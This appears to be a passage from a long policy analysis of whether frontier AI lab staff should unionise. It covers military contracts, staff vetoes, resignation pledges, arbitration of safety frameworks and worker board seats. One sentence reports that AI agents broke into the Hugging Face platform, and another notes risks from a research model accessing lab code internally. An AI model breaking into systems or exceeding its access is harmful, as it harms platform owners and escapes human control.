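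| The law may lag behind the technology | Helps | Strong | Partly works |

Executives do sometimes influence wars. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Many people thought one businessman should not have had that choice. Giving a thousand employees a veto would hardly solve that problem, because it would add a second unelected body to the first. The employees could only block sales, not force them, which limits the damage. But nobody outside the union could replace members who misjudged a war, whereas shareholders can replace an executive who does.

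The same point works well for consultation, because managers would still decide and only have to listen to more people first. Google says it already does some of this. According to EconoTimes, it told the BBC that it gives employees channels to raise concerns and checks public-sector contracts against its principles. But Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that the company's oversight of military work was neither meaningful nor sufficient.

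The reply about labour is the best defence of a right to refuse. Democracies have accepted such refusals even in wartime. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States let conscientious objectors avoid combat, usually in return for other service, but did not let them choose the targets. If a state can tolerate refusal by conscripts, it can tolerate refusal by an engineer who is free to resign. Even the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, expressly excludes employment contracts.

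A veto withholds more than the objector's own labour, because it also stops colleagues who are willing to do the work. Mass refusal is harder to classify, because it can leave the government without a supplier, just as a veto would. But 300 specialists who each decline the work could also all resign, and nobody would accuse them of seizing power. The important question is whether each of them chose freely. British law helps protect that choice by forbidding unions to discipline members who work through a strike.

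Legislatures can overrule everyone involved. Congress could require human approval for every strike by an AI-guided weapon, forbid suppliers to attach conditions, or pay for the government to train its own models. No union contract could prevent any of these. Refusal and consultation rights would not limit Congress. In principle a veto would not either, but Congress could take years to pass a law overriding it, and a war could start before then. Katsas warned that AI models could shut down unexpectedly and make important military operations fail. A veto that applied only when a contract came up for signing or renewal would largely avoid this danger, but one that let staff interrupt a running service would not.

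Anthropic also used the argument about outdated law in the case of surveillance. People who build a model often learn what it can do before legislators have heard of it, which is a strong reason to consult them and let them tell legislators what they know. It also gives an individual more reason to want a right to refuse, because "lawful" is less reassuring when the law is ten years out of date. A veto is harder to justify, because somebody has to decide when the law is outdated, and staff who dislike a lawful use will be tempted to say the law is outdated. The argument could justify a delay while legislators consider the question, but not a ban that continues after they have voted for the use.

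### Are unions themselves undemocratic?

DeepMind's managers at first told staff that unions were not democratic, according to organisers who spoke to Steinhorn. She did not publish a reply from the company, so its exact argument is unknown. The claim could mean two things.

The claim that the unions are undemocratic is mostly wrong if it means that they treat their own members undemocratically. The DeepMind unions need to win a secret ballot, and British law requires them to elect their leaders. The staff did not elect the managers who made the claim, and Google did not ask the staff before signing its Pentagon agreement. The claim has some merit, though, because a low turnout could let a quarter of the office choose who represents the rest. National officers of the Communication Workers Union also answer largely to postal and telecoms workers, who may have little interest in Gemini.

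The managers' objection could also mean that a union is not accountable to the public, which is true, but equally true of Google. Steinhorn replies that unions exist to negotiate for as many people as are involved, which addresses only the first meaning. The people most affected by a military contract are soldiers, taxpayers and those the weapons might kill. None of them can vote in the DeepMind ballot, so running the union well would not make it represent them any better.

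### Do staff want what the public wants?

The objection would worry people less if lab staff and voters wanted the same things. The older evidence suggests that the two groups agreed about the most extreme uses, and that most AI workers did not object to military work in general.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 American AI professionals for a 2020 study, and more than three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon. They preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones. Two years later the research organisation RAND published a survey that included software engineers at three large Silicon Valley companies. Most were comfortable with a range of military uses, but about a third were uncomfortable with uses involving lethal force.

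Weapons that choose and attack targets without human control drew much stronger opposition. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, an overwhelming majority opposed their field working on lethal autonomous weapons, while far fewer objected to military logistics. The public also seemed opposed to the weapons. In an Ipsos poll across 28 countries in the winter of 2020–21, 61% opposed using these weapons in war. A campaign group that wants to ban them commissioned the poll, which may have affected the wording.

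These surveys suggest that a limit on autonomous weapons would have had broad support inside and outside the industry. The DeepMind unions' demand to end all use by the US military would probably have been a minority position even among AI professionals. But the surveys predate ChatGPT, the war in Gaza and the Pentagon contracts of 2026, and few respondents worked at frontier labs.

Polls published in 2025 asked mostly about regulation. Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development. The Pew Research Center found that more than half of AI experts and more than half of the public worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. These results support the case for limits, but not necessarily for letting staff set them, because the people surveyed were asking their government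 to act.

Evidence from 2026 about staff opinion comes mainly from petitions. The nearly 1,000 Google employees who signed the joint letter with OpenAI staff were well under 1% of Google's workforce, and the rest may have agreed, disagreed or been afraid to sign. No one appears to have published a poll in which frontier-lab staff and the general public answered the same questions about military contracts. It would be useful to ask both groups about specific uses, from payroll to choosing targets, and who should decide on each.

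It would also have to choose which public to ask. DeepMind's London staff object to what the American and Israeli governments do with Google's AI, and British opinion could differ from American or Israeli opinion. Even if the staff and the public agreed, that would not settle who has the right to decide. If 61% of voters oppose a weapon and their government buys it anyway, staff who block the sale are doing what most voters want. But those voters may have chosen the government for other reasons and still prefer to let it decide.

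## Would organising keep worried staff in the labs or drive them out?

Organising could keep worried staff in the labs or drive them out, probably depending on whether they win anything. A union gives people who dislike their lab's direction an alternative to keeping quiet or resigning. But a failed campaign could leave a lab with fewer such people than before. That would do the most damage at a lab that presents caution about AI risk as central to its purpose and recruits on that basis. Anthropic is the clearest example.

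### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, in his sense, makes people try voice for longer before they go.

Hirschman noticed that exit can make an organisation worse, though economists usually expect it to help because a firm that loses customers has to do better. Nigeria's railway kept running badly even though lorries had taken much of its trade. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest, while public money covered its losses.

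Leading AI researchers can leave easily because rival labs want to hire them. Unvested equity keeps many of them from leaving, but Anthropic staff will be better able to afford to leave as they gain the right to sell more of their shares during 2027. If Hirschman is right, the researchers most troubled by a broken promise will leave first, and management will hear fewer complaints about the next one.

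Hirschman also thought voice works better when exit is possible, since managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. A lab union therefore needs members who could easily find another job but choose to stay for now.

### How a failed campaign could empty a lab

A threat to resign can backfire if management ignores it. *What if AI safety employees unionised* describes a hypothetical researcher who promises to quit if the lab crosses a certain line, stays when it does, and is less convincing when making the same threat again. A group faces much the same problem. If 100 of a lab's 400 worried researchers threaten to leave over a release and the lab goes ahead, they can either resign, in which case the lab loses a quarter of its worried staff, or stay and lose credibility.

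Managers can also push organisers out. Google openly dismissed people who occupied its offices in 2024, but a manager can pressure someone to leave more quietly by giving them a poor review or a dull project. Either is illegal if the motive is to punish union activity, but that motive is hard to prove.

Some people leave because nobody will discuss what worries them. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, tried to raise Project Nimbus with her colleagues, but a senior manager refused to put it on the agenda of a team meeting. She then posted news articles about it in internal channels, and those containing the word "genocide" were removed under a rule against aggressive language.

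Winning recognition also carries risks for a worried minority, because a union decides by majority vote. Suppose a researcher thinks the lab should stop training larger models, and her union votes to trade its safety clause for protection against layoffs. Before the vote, she could believe that most of her colleagues secretly agreed with her, but now she knows they don't and has less reason to stay.

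In the United States she may also have less legal protection than she had without a union. In *Emporium Capwell* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that labour law did not protect two Black employees whom a San Francisco department store had dismissed for picketing it over racial discrimination. They had picketed because they thought their union's formal complaint was too slow, and the court held that they were trying to bargain separately from the union that represented everyone. Worried researchers who demanded their own talks with a unionised lab could be in the same position. They could still criticise the lab, or try to win the next union election.

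Staff who are happy with the lab's direction could also leave after losing a vote. An engineer who supports military work might quit DeepMind if the union won its demands, and the remaining staff would then be more cautious on average.

### When cautious staff gather in one lab

A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* pointed out that when worried staff move to a lab that takes safety more seriously, the other labs have fewer employees who share their concerns. A union at those labs is then less likely to make them safer.

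Suppose two labs have 1,000 staff each, and 400 people at Lab A and 360 at Lab B are worried about AI risk. The union at each lab votes on whether to demand a safety clause. All the worried staff vote for it, as do a quarter of the others. Then 100 worried people move from Lab B to Lab A, which has the better reputation. Later, a campaign at Lab A fails and 200 of its worried staff leave the industry. Each lab replaces those who leave with people who are not worried, a quarter of whom would also vote for the clause.

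| Stage | Lab | Staff | Worried staff | Votes for the clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 550 (55%) | Passes |
| | B | 1,000 | 360 (36%) | 520 (52%) | Passes |
| After 100 move from B to A | A | 1,100 | 500 (45%) | 650 (59%) | Passes |
| | B | 1,000 | 260 (26%) | 445 (44.5%) | Fails |
| After 200 resign from A | A | 1,100 | 300 (27%) | 500 (45%) | Fails |
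| | B | 1,000 | 260 (26%) | 445 (44.5%) | Fails |

When worried staff move from Lab B to Lab A, their number in the industry stays the same, but they lose the vote at Lab B and only enlarge a majority they already had at Lab A. They also come to depend on a single lab, so one failed campaign there would lose them that vote too.

Gathering at one lab can help when worried staff are scarcer. If each lab had only 200, the clause would get 40% of the vote at both and fail. If the 200 at Lab B replaced 200 unworried staff at Lab A, Lab A would have 400 worried staff and the clause would pass there with 55%. So worried staff should spread out if there are enough of them to win at several labs, and otherwise gather where they can win at least once. No public survey shows which situation the real labs are in.

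Safety-minded staff have already been gathering at certain labs without any union. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over how it handled safety, and many worried researchers have joined them since. A union could give cautious people a reason to stay at a less careful lab. But if only one lab had a union with a say over safety, that lab would attract even more of them.

### Whom the lab hires next

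Another objection under *Unions for AI safety?* is that if managers come to believe safety-minded people want to slow the company down, its hiring teams will start to filter them out. Such filtering can change how a lab's staff vote even if nobody leaves.

Suppose Lab A, with its original 1,000 staff, hires 500 more in a year. If 40% of the new hires are worried, the same share as among existing staff, the clause keeps its 55% support. If screening cuts that share to 20%, worried staff fall to a third of the total and the clause fails with exactly half the votes. Growth like this is normal for a frontier lab, and OpenAI roughly doubled its staff in 2023.

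British construction companies did something similar for years. In 2009 the data protection regulator found that more than 40 of them had used a secret blacklist of about 3,200 workers. Some were on it for union activity, and some had complained about safety on building sites.

British and American law forbid employers to reject applicants for belonging to a union, but applicants may have less protection for their views on AI. A British appeal tribunal ruled in 2009 that discrimination law can protect a belief in man-made climate change, so a belief that AI threatens humanity might also qualify, though this seems to be untested. Most American states offer private employees no comparable protection for such views.

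Screening out worried applicants would harm a safety-focused lab more than screening harmed a builder, because the lab needs people who care about AI risk to do its safety research, and its reputation for caution helps it recruit them. Managers might try to keep worried applicants and reject only likely organisers, but few applicants mention union plans at an interview. The lab could more easily put worried people in safety teams and choose less worried ones to train its main models. Overall hiring figures would not show that change, even though a research strike depends mainly on the people who train the models.

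### Should worried staff quit on principle?

In autumn 2026, people who fear advanced AI argued publicly about whether they should work at the labs at all. Scott Alexander, who also urged lab employees to unionise, started the argument with *Against SURA*, a post on LessWrong. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that careful companies should stop even if their rivals carry on, and that worried employees should resign even if their lab is better than its competitors. It applies even to people who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

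Alexander would prefer an international pause but doubts it will happen. His fallback is for the companies that take the danger most seriously to stay ahead of the rest, stop when their models become truly dangerous, and use their lead to make one model safe. If the worried staff have all resigned by then, those companies will be less likely to stop and less able to do the safety work.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He accepts that the world may well need a fallback, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks people who quit and raise the alarm clearly help the case for a pause. He also expects a moderate version of SURA to help the fallback, though he is less sure of that.

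Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that a lab that races now to be careful later is doing the same thing as a lab that just races. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. The fallback seems to fail this test, because staff at almost any lab can persuade themselves that theirs is the responsible one.

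Alexander answered that he too would prefer a bargain among governments or, failing that, among the most careful companies. Pace (2026) reports in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* that Alexander accepted those companies might fail to agree on a pause.

An employee who stays is partly betting that the lab will stop in time. That seems a poor bet for someone acting alone, since Google and Anthropic have both withdrawn promises that worried staff relied on, but a better one if staff can act together to make the lab stop. Alexander's case against quitting is therefore more convincing alongside his case for a union.

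People also disagree about how easily a lab can replace those who leave. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, writes that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the lab will replace an alignment researcher who quits with someone equally skilled who doesn't care about the danger. The usual argument for a union is that these people are very hard to replace. Both claims can be true, because a lab that can replace one researcher in a month may be unable to replace 300 at once. Halberstadt himself thinks resignations have more effect when employees coordinate them.

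Anyone who accepts both points should hesitate to quit alone but take a joint walkout seriously. The balance is different for someone with rare skills who trains the main models, because their departure might slow the lab down, which Mowshowitz would count as a benefit.

A lab could also pause without losing its worried staff or the people it would need to resume. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a company stop the work that makes its models more capable, move those researchers to alignment or products, and start training again if its rivals do not pause too. A union could ask for this arrangement, and members who feared for their jobs would find it easier to support than a shutdown.

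### Two resignations and what followed

Jacob Coxon, a senior employee, left Anthropic in early September 2026. He thought that a model powerful enough to improve itself repeatedly had a real chance of causing human extinction. His departure became a major national story in the United States (Yglesias, 2026, *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*). Yglesias at first thought little of the news because the AI industry is full of people who share Coxon's fear. He later concluded that most of the public assumes nobody would build something they believed could kill everyone. Coxon convinced people that his fear was sincere by leaving, as they would expect of someone who held it.

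The timing helped him, because AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the public was already alarmed. The next resignation may get less attention, since in October Biddle was already describing "a wave of other AI researchers" who had quit over similar fears.

Coxon seems to have won no specific change at Anthropic, which went public two months later. The company also lost a senior person who would probably have voted for caution. It is too early to know whether he did more good by resigning than he would have by staying, because that depends on whether public alarm leads to new laws.

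Liguori had spent over a year trying to change DeepMind from within. She had joined in 2023 and was working on saving power in the electricity grid. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Gaza, and she later joined the union drive and signed the April letter against the Pentagon deal. Breese reports that the Project Nimbus contract forbids Google from shutting down the service or denying it to particular Israeli agencies. If so, Google could hardly have given Liguori what she most wanted without breaking the contract.

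When she resigned on 20 October, she also made public the lifelong ban on criticism in DeepMind's contracts. She had been prepared to be fired, but the risk that Google might sue her frightened her more. According to Steinhorn, Liguori looked into it and found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause.

Dozens of her former colleagues then discussed the clause in an internal group, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report. The headline of Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) credits her with inspiring them.

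Google made concessions within about two weeks. It eased the terms for new hires and said that it did not apply the restriction to former employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). In early November an executive gave British staff the same assurance about people who criticise the company after leaving. The staff still wanted Google to change their existing contracts, because it could withdraw an assurance much more easily than a contract term. Google was still considering this change in December, and it kept its contracts with both militaries.

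Liguori therefore won a concession on the right to criticise the company, but none on the work she had resigned over. Nobody can say how much of that concession she would have won without her colleagues, who could press the company from inside and some of whom already knew how to organise. Hirschman came to a similar view about East Germany. He had expected exit to weaken protest, but wrote in 1993 that the flight of thousands of people to the West in 1989 had helped set off mass demonstrations among those who stayed.

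Gag clauses like DeepMind's keep people quiet when they leave. British law cancels any contract term that stops a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, such as one about a crime or a danger to health. But an engineer who tells a newspaper that a lawful military contract is immoral may not be protected, so a gag clause can still be frightening.

Anthropic gave up similar terms earlier. In a 2024 statement on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a thread run by a LessWrong administrator, it said it had used them in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. It said it was removing them and promised not to enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. A union that wanted departing members to be able to warn the public could ask for the same promise in writing.

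### Could a union keep worried people in?

Supporters of a union say it offers an alternative to silence and resignation. Liguori's last months at DeepMind suggest why someone might want one. After the Pentagon deal, she stopped working by using up her sick leave and holiday. This was in effect a one-person research strike, and it changed nothing. If several hundred colleagues had openly stopped work with her, management would at least have had to respond.

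Research on other industries gives some support to the idea that organising would keep worried staff in the labs. The economist Richard Freeman found in 1980 that American union members quit less often than similar non-union workers, even after he allowed for differences in pay. Surveys from the same period found that union members were often less satisfied with their work. In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), Freeman and James Medoff argued that a union encourages people to voice complaints instead of leaving.

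However, those workers also had benefits that grew with length of service, which made leaving expensive whether or not anyone listened to their complaints. They mostly complained about things a union could improve, such as shifts or unfair supervisors. A researcher worried about extinction wants a change in company policy, which a lab doesn't have to discuss with the union. If the union can't deliver that, she may stay an extra year and then leave.

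DeepMind has lost worried staff during its union campaign, including Alex Turner, Liguori and Andreas Kirsch. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report on several workers who objected to military use, some of whom had recently resigned. These departures are weak evidence that the union could not keep people, because it was unrecognised and could not make Google negotiate. The organisers may still have persuaded others to wait for the ballot.

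If the unions win, DeepMind's London office could provide a much better test. An independent researcher could survey staff confidentially before the ballot, ask how worried they are, and record who leaves over the next two years. Suppose 300 of the 1,200 staff are worried, and the departures look like this:

| Share who leave in a year | Before recognition | After, if the union keeps worried staff | After, if everyone just gets better pay |
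|---|---|---|---|
| Worried staff | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Other staff | 10% | 10% | 6% |

In the middle column, only the worried staff become less likely to leave, as expected if the union gives them hope of changing something. In the last column, both groups' departure rates fall by the same proportion, which a pay rise could explain even if staff had gained no say. Departures among Google's AI researchers in California, who have no recognised union, would show whether the whole job market had changed.

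In the middle column, 36 worried people leave in a year instead of 60, a difference that is probably too large to be chance. A fall from 60 to 51 could easily be chance. The researcher would also need to repeat the survey to check whether the people who stayed are still worried, because those who have stopped worrying don't help a campaign for caution.

The most useful figures on departures would come from the months after a union defeat, for instance if Google renewed its Pentagon contract over the union's objections. If worried staff then left faster than they had before the union was recognised, the union would only have delayed their departure.

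## Would a narrower form of staff say answer the objections?

A narrower form of staff say can answer some of the objections, but usually by giving staff less power. None of these six arrangements gives staff a general veto over what a lab sells or releases. All but the last need management's agreement in practice, because the law rarely requires a lab to accept them.

| Arrangement | What sets it off | Who decides | What follows |
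|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience clause | One employee objects | The employee, or an arbitrator if the lab disputes the case | Other work, or a paid exit |
| Notice and consultation | The lab plans a military contract | Management | A short wait and a written explanation |
| Arbitration of safety commitments | The union complains of a breach | An outside arbitrator | An order to complete a test or safeguard |
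| Joint safety committee | Two members ask for a delay | Staff, managers and an outside chair | A delay of about two weeks |
| Staff seats on the board | A decision reaches the board | All directors | Whatever the majority chooses |
| Resignation pledge | The lab seems to cross a stated line | A third party | Those who signed resign |

### A conscience clause

Courts may interpret a right to refuse narrowly. In Britain, the Abortion Act 1967 lets doctors and nurses decline to take part in abortions. Two Glasgow midwives argued that this also let them refuse to supervise colleagues who were taking part, but in 2014 the Supreme Court limited the right to hands-on work. By the same reasoning, a clause at a lab might protect an engineer who connects a model to a weapons system, but not one who makes the general model better at reading satellite images.

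The Muslim News reports that DeepMind's organisers want Google to promise not to create technology "designed to cause direct harm". A conscience clause with that wording would miss a general model, which nobody designs to cause harm even if an army later uses it to choose targets. A better clause would depend on how the customer uses the model:

> An employee may decline to adapt, test or support a model for any system that selects people as targets or directs force at them. The lab will offer other work at the same pay and will not hold the refusal against the employee. If the lab learns, or has good reason to believe, that a customer uses a general model this way, it will tell everyone who works on that model within 30 days. Any of them may then ask for other work. If the lab finds none within three months, that employee may leave and keep the shares due to vest over the next year.

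The paid exit resembles the one in a French law of 1935, which lets journalists resign with severance pay if their newspaper's character changes in a way that offends their conscience.

Suppose a lab sells a general model to an army for office work, and a year later the army uses it to pick targets. The army might not need a different model. Lawfare points out that one AI system could in theory survey a country, identify targets and carry out the attack. An engineer asked to connect the model to the targeting software could refuse at once. Those who train the general model could ask to move once the lab had told them about the new use. Sofia Liguori, who worked on electricity grids, would probably have gained little from either right. According to Biddle, by the time she resigned she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would benefit society overall.

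The lab could most easily get around the clause by not finding out what the army does with the model, especially on a classified network. Because the clause says "good reason to believe", the lab at least couldn't ignore credible press reports. If most of the people who train the model asked to move, the clause could work like a veto. But the three-month wait gives the lab time to replace them, and it can keep selling the model in the meantime.

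### Notice and consultation on military contracts

Alex Turner has published the proposal he sent to DeepMind's chief executive before Google signed its Pentagon deal. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would create a seven-person review body. At least four would be AI researchers, two would come from teams that work with government customers, and one would be an expert from another field, such as the law of war.

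The body would check contracts against two standards. One requires human control over each decision to use force, and the other forbids using AI to profile people whom nobody has specific grounds to investigate. If either standard might apply to a contract, the body would have ten working days to review it before the company signed, and could take ten more. If it found a breach, the chief scientist or chief executive would have to start fixing the problem or explain in writing why they were going ahead. Contracts for things like translation or logistics could start immediately, with a review afterwards.

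Management could still sign anything, but a yearly report would show all AI staff how often it had overridden the body. Staff assigned to a government project could also ask whether it met the standards and get an answer within ten working days. If leaders had overridden a finding against the project, the company could not make those employees keep working on it. This would make a conscience clause much more useful, because staff could learn that a project had failed its review without seeing any secret details.

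The proposal gives staff less say than a union would want. The chief scientist would appoint all seven members and could remove any of them by giving written reasons. A union could ask for staff to elect the four researchers.

Turner expected Google's cloud division to push deals through any loophole, such as by signing a contract for office work and widening it later. He would therefore let any two members of the body reopen a contract at any time. Secrecy is harder to deal with. Under his plan, two or three members would have top-secret clearance, and the company could not hide a contract's existence or the agency involved from the body. But the government decides what is classified and might refuse these terms. Reviewers would also need the full contract, because many of these deals seem to fall outside the standard federal purchasing rules. According to Lawfare, the limits in such deals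 are whatever the two sides negotiate.

### Arbitration of safety commitments

Unions have used arbitration to enforce safety promises that mainly protect people a company doesn't employ. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, about 200 clothing brands signed a binding safety agreement with two global union federations. The unions later took two brands to arbitration for failing to get dangerous factories repaired on time, and one settled for $2.3 million.

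A clause for a lab could read:

> Once the lab starts safety tests on a model, it will follow the safety framework then in force until it releases that model. It may make the framework stricter at any time. It may loosen the framework for that model only after giving all staff 30 days' notice and its reasons. If the union believes the lab has broken this clause in a way that could affect safety, it may go to an arbitrator, who will see all relevant records and decide within 14 days. The lab will not release the model before the arbitrator decides. The arbitrator may order the lab to complete a test or safeguard, but may not rewrite the framework.

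Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a good test. The company planned to release it under ASL-3, a set of safeguards that includes protection against theft of the model. On 14 May, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", and called the revision minor. It released the model eight days later. Critics objected that the exception might cover a large share of technical staff, and that outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard.

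If testing had begun by 14 May, the sample clause would have let Anthropic apply the new wording to Opus 4 from 13 June. To release the model in May, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, if the policy required that standard for this model. Anthropic could have disputed that the policy did, because it described the launch under ASL-3 as a precaution taken before it was sure the model needed those protections. The arbitrator would have had to settle that question and then perhaps check the company's security. Anthropic might well have won, but staff would have had an answer from someone who had seen the records.

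The condition that a breach "could affect safety" keeps out complaints about trivial breaches. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted finishing a round of tests three days late. A lab would probably also want to limit the union to one complaint per model.

A lab could evade the clause by making vaguer promises. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite turned some commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, and an arbitrator cannot find that a company has broken a recommendation. The lab could also loosen its framework before testing begins. The clause would therefore prevent last-minute changes, but not an open change of policy like the one Anthropic made that February. Tech Policy Press warns that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise the limits in Anthropic's military contracts. An arbitration clause would give some protection against a change of leadership, because it would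 bind new managers until the agreement expired.

### A joint committee that can delay a release

An arbitrator can act only if the lab has broken a promise, but a committee could also act when a test gives a worrying result that nobody foresaw.

Swedish law lets a workplace safety representative halt work that seriously and immediately threatens employees' lives or health if the manager will not act. The halt lasts until a government inspector decides, and the representative is not liable for its cost. In Ontario, a trained worker representative and a trained management representative must normally agree before they can stop dangerous work.

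A lab could combine the two approaches. Suppose the committee had three members elected by staff, three managers, and an outside safety expert as chair. Any two members could ask for a delay, four votes would impose it for 14 days, and the chair alone could extend it once. The staff members would need to persuade the chair or a manager to delay a release, and nobody could delay it for more than four weeks.

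Managers could get around the committee by claiming that a model hasn't been released if it is called a preview, offered to a few large customers, or used only inside the company. Internal use can be dangerous too, because a model that does AI research may have access to the lab's code and computers before any customer sees it. The agreement should therefore also cover the first internal use. Managers could also hand over test results the night before a launch, so the committee needs a guaranteed number of days to read them.

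### What happens when workers sit on boards

A 1994 change in German law split otherwise similar companies into two groups. Stock corporations founded before 10 August that year had to keep giving workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses top managers and helps decide on large investments. Those founded later had no worker directors unless they grew beyond 500 employees. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared corporations founded within two years of the cutoff on either side. As a check, it also compared older and younger companies of another legal type, for which the rules had not changed.

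In 1991, Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Firms and workers could negotiate its form, and most chose an advisory council. If they could not agree, workers could claim 20% of the seats on the board or in the management group. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared firms that had been above and below the threshold, before and after the law.

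| Outcome | Germany | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, allowing for who works there | 0.4% to 2.3% higher, could be chance | 1.6% higher, could be chance |
| Investment | Fixed assets 54% to 73% higher, could be chance | More capital per worker, could be chance |
| Productivity | 2% to 8% higher, could be chance | About 7% higher |
| Workers moving to another job | Not reported | 0.7 percentage points lower, could be chance |
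| Workers losing their jobs | Not reported | About 2 percentage points lower, a fall of 14% |

The German pay estimates are precise enough to make an effect above 4% unlikely. The investment estimates are much less certain, but they don't support a well-known 1979 prediction that worker directors would turn a company's assets into pay until investors stopped funding it.

Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, suggest that the effects are small partly because shareholders can outvote the worker directors and partly because many European firms already consult their staff informally. They are cautious about applying the results to the United States, though a study of large French firms found similar results even though relations between workers and managers are more hostile there.

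A lab could therefore probably add a few staff directors without scaring off investors, but those directors might not change many decisions. Votes on German supervisory boards are often unanimous, which could mean that worker directors persuade the other directors beforehand or that worker directors usually go along with the rest. Neither study measured whether companies made safer products, and most of the German companies had fewer than 500 employees, far fewer than a frontier lab.

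The Finnish results also support two of the objections to a union. Worker representatives said their main aims were to avoid layoffs and keep employment stable, and the fall in job losses suggests they had some success. The lack of a clear effect on voluntary departures weakens the hope that worker representation would keep worried researchers from leaving.

More than 90% of OpenAI's employees demanded Sam Altman's return after the board dismissed him in 2023, so directors elected by staff would probably have voted against the dismissal. If safety was part of the reason for it, staff directors could have weakened the most safety-minded board decision so far.

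Staff directors would at least hear about a military contract before the company signed it, if the contract came to the board. But they usually could not tell their colleagues, because directors have to keep board business confidential. Managers could also leave the decision to a committee with no staff representatives, or to a parent company. For example, a seat on DeepMind's board would not help much with a contract that Google signs.

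### A pledge to resign

Staff could organise a resignation pledge without the lab's permission. They would sign privately with a third party, such as a law firm, which would check that they worked at the lab and publish the number of signatures but not the names. The pledge would take effect only after, say, 300 people had signed, so nobody would have to resign alone. The third party would also judge whether the lab had done what the signers had pledged to resign over.

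The wording of that line matters most. It should describe something an outsider can check, such as "the lab releases a model without publishing the test results that its framework requires," because people would keep arguing about whether a lab had crossed a vaguer line such as "the lab starts racing."

Few employees may sign a pledge to resign. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes figures showing that 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees (9.8%) had signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI soon after it came out, and pledging to resign is a much bigger commitment. If a quarter of those signers also made the pledge, about 136 people would be threatening to leave. In the earlier example, where each departure costs the lab $5 million and breaking the promise is worth $600 million, the threat would work only if managers thought it at least 88% likely that all of them would leave.

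Those who sign could make the threat more believable by placing some of their vested shares with the third party, which would give the shares to charity if the signers stayed after the lab crossed the line. Staff on work visas would need other help. Nonprofit research organisations in the US are exempt from the annual cap on new H-1B visas, so such an organisation could offer to employ these staff, but the jobs would have to be real.

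The lab's best response is to stop just short of the line or to offer large bonuses to people who stay. If the pledge took effect, the lab would lose many of its most cautious employees at once. A pledge to stop improving the main models for three months would avoid that, but it would amount to a research strike and carry the same legal risks.

### What auditors and whistleblower laws already cover

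California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, already covers part of what an arbitrator would do. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. Developers can still change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A lab that loosened its framework eight days before a release could wait until three weeks after the release to explain why.

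The same law protects employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it offers little protection to someone who objects to a lawful Pentagon contract. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, but that Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military purposes.

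Outside review is still largely voluntary. Labs agree to let government institutes and private evaluators test some models before release. Companies that signed a European code of practice are expected to use independent evaluators for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and has to approve the reviewers.

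Auditors mostly see what a lab gives them, on dates agreed in advance. Staff may notice that a colleague has dropped an awkward test, or that managers have begun to talk about changing the framework, weeks before an auditor has anything to read. Staff can also refuse to do the work, which an auditor cannot do for them.

### How the six compare

| Arrangement | Staff with shares may prefer speed | Nobody elected the staff | Members' jobs come first | Worried staff may leave |
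|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience clause | Answers it, since one person can act | Answers it | Mostly answers it, though a union could trade the clause away | Helps them stay |
| Notice and consultation | Partly, since it also informs the worried minority | Answers it | Partly | Helps a little |
| Arbitration | Partly, since the union has to bring the case | Mostly answers it, since the lab wrote the promise | Partly, since the union could drop the case for a pay rise | Helps if staff win cases |
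| Joint safety committee | Does not answer it | Partly, since delays are short | Partly | Helps if it ever delays a release |
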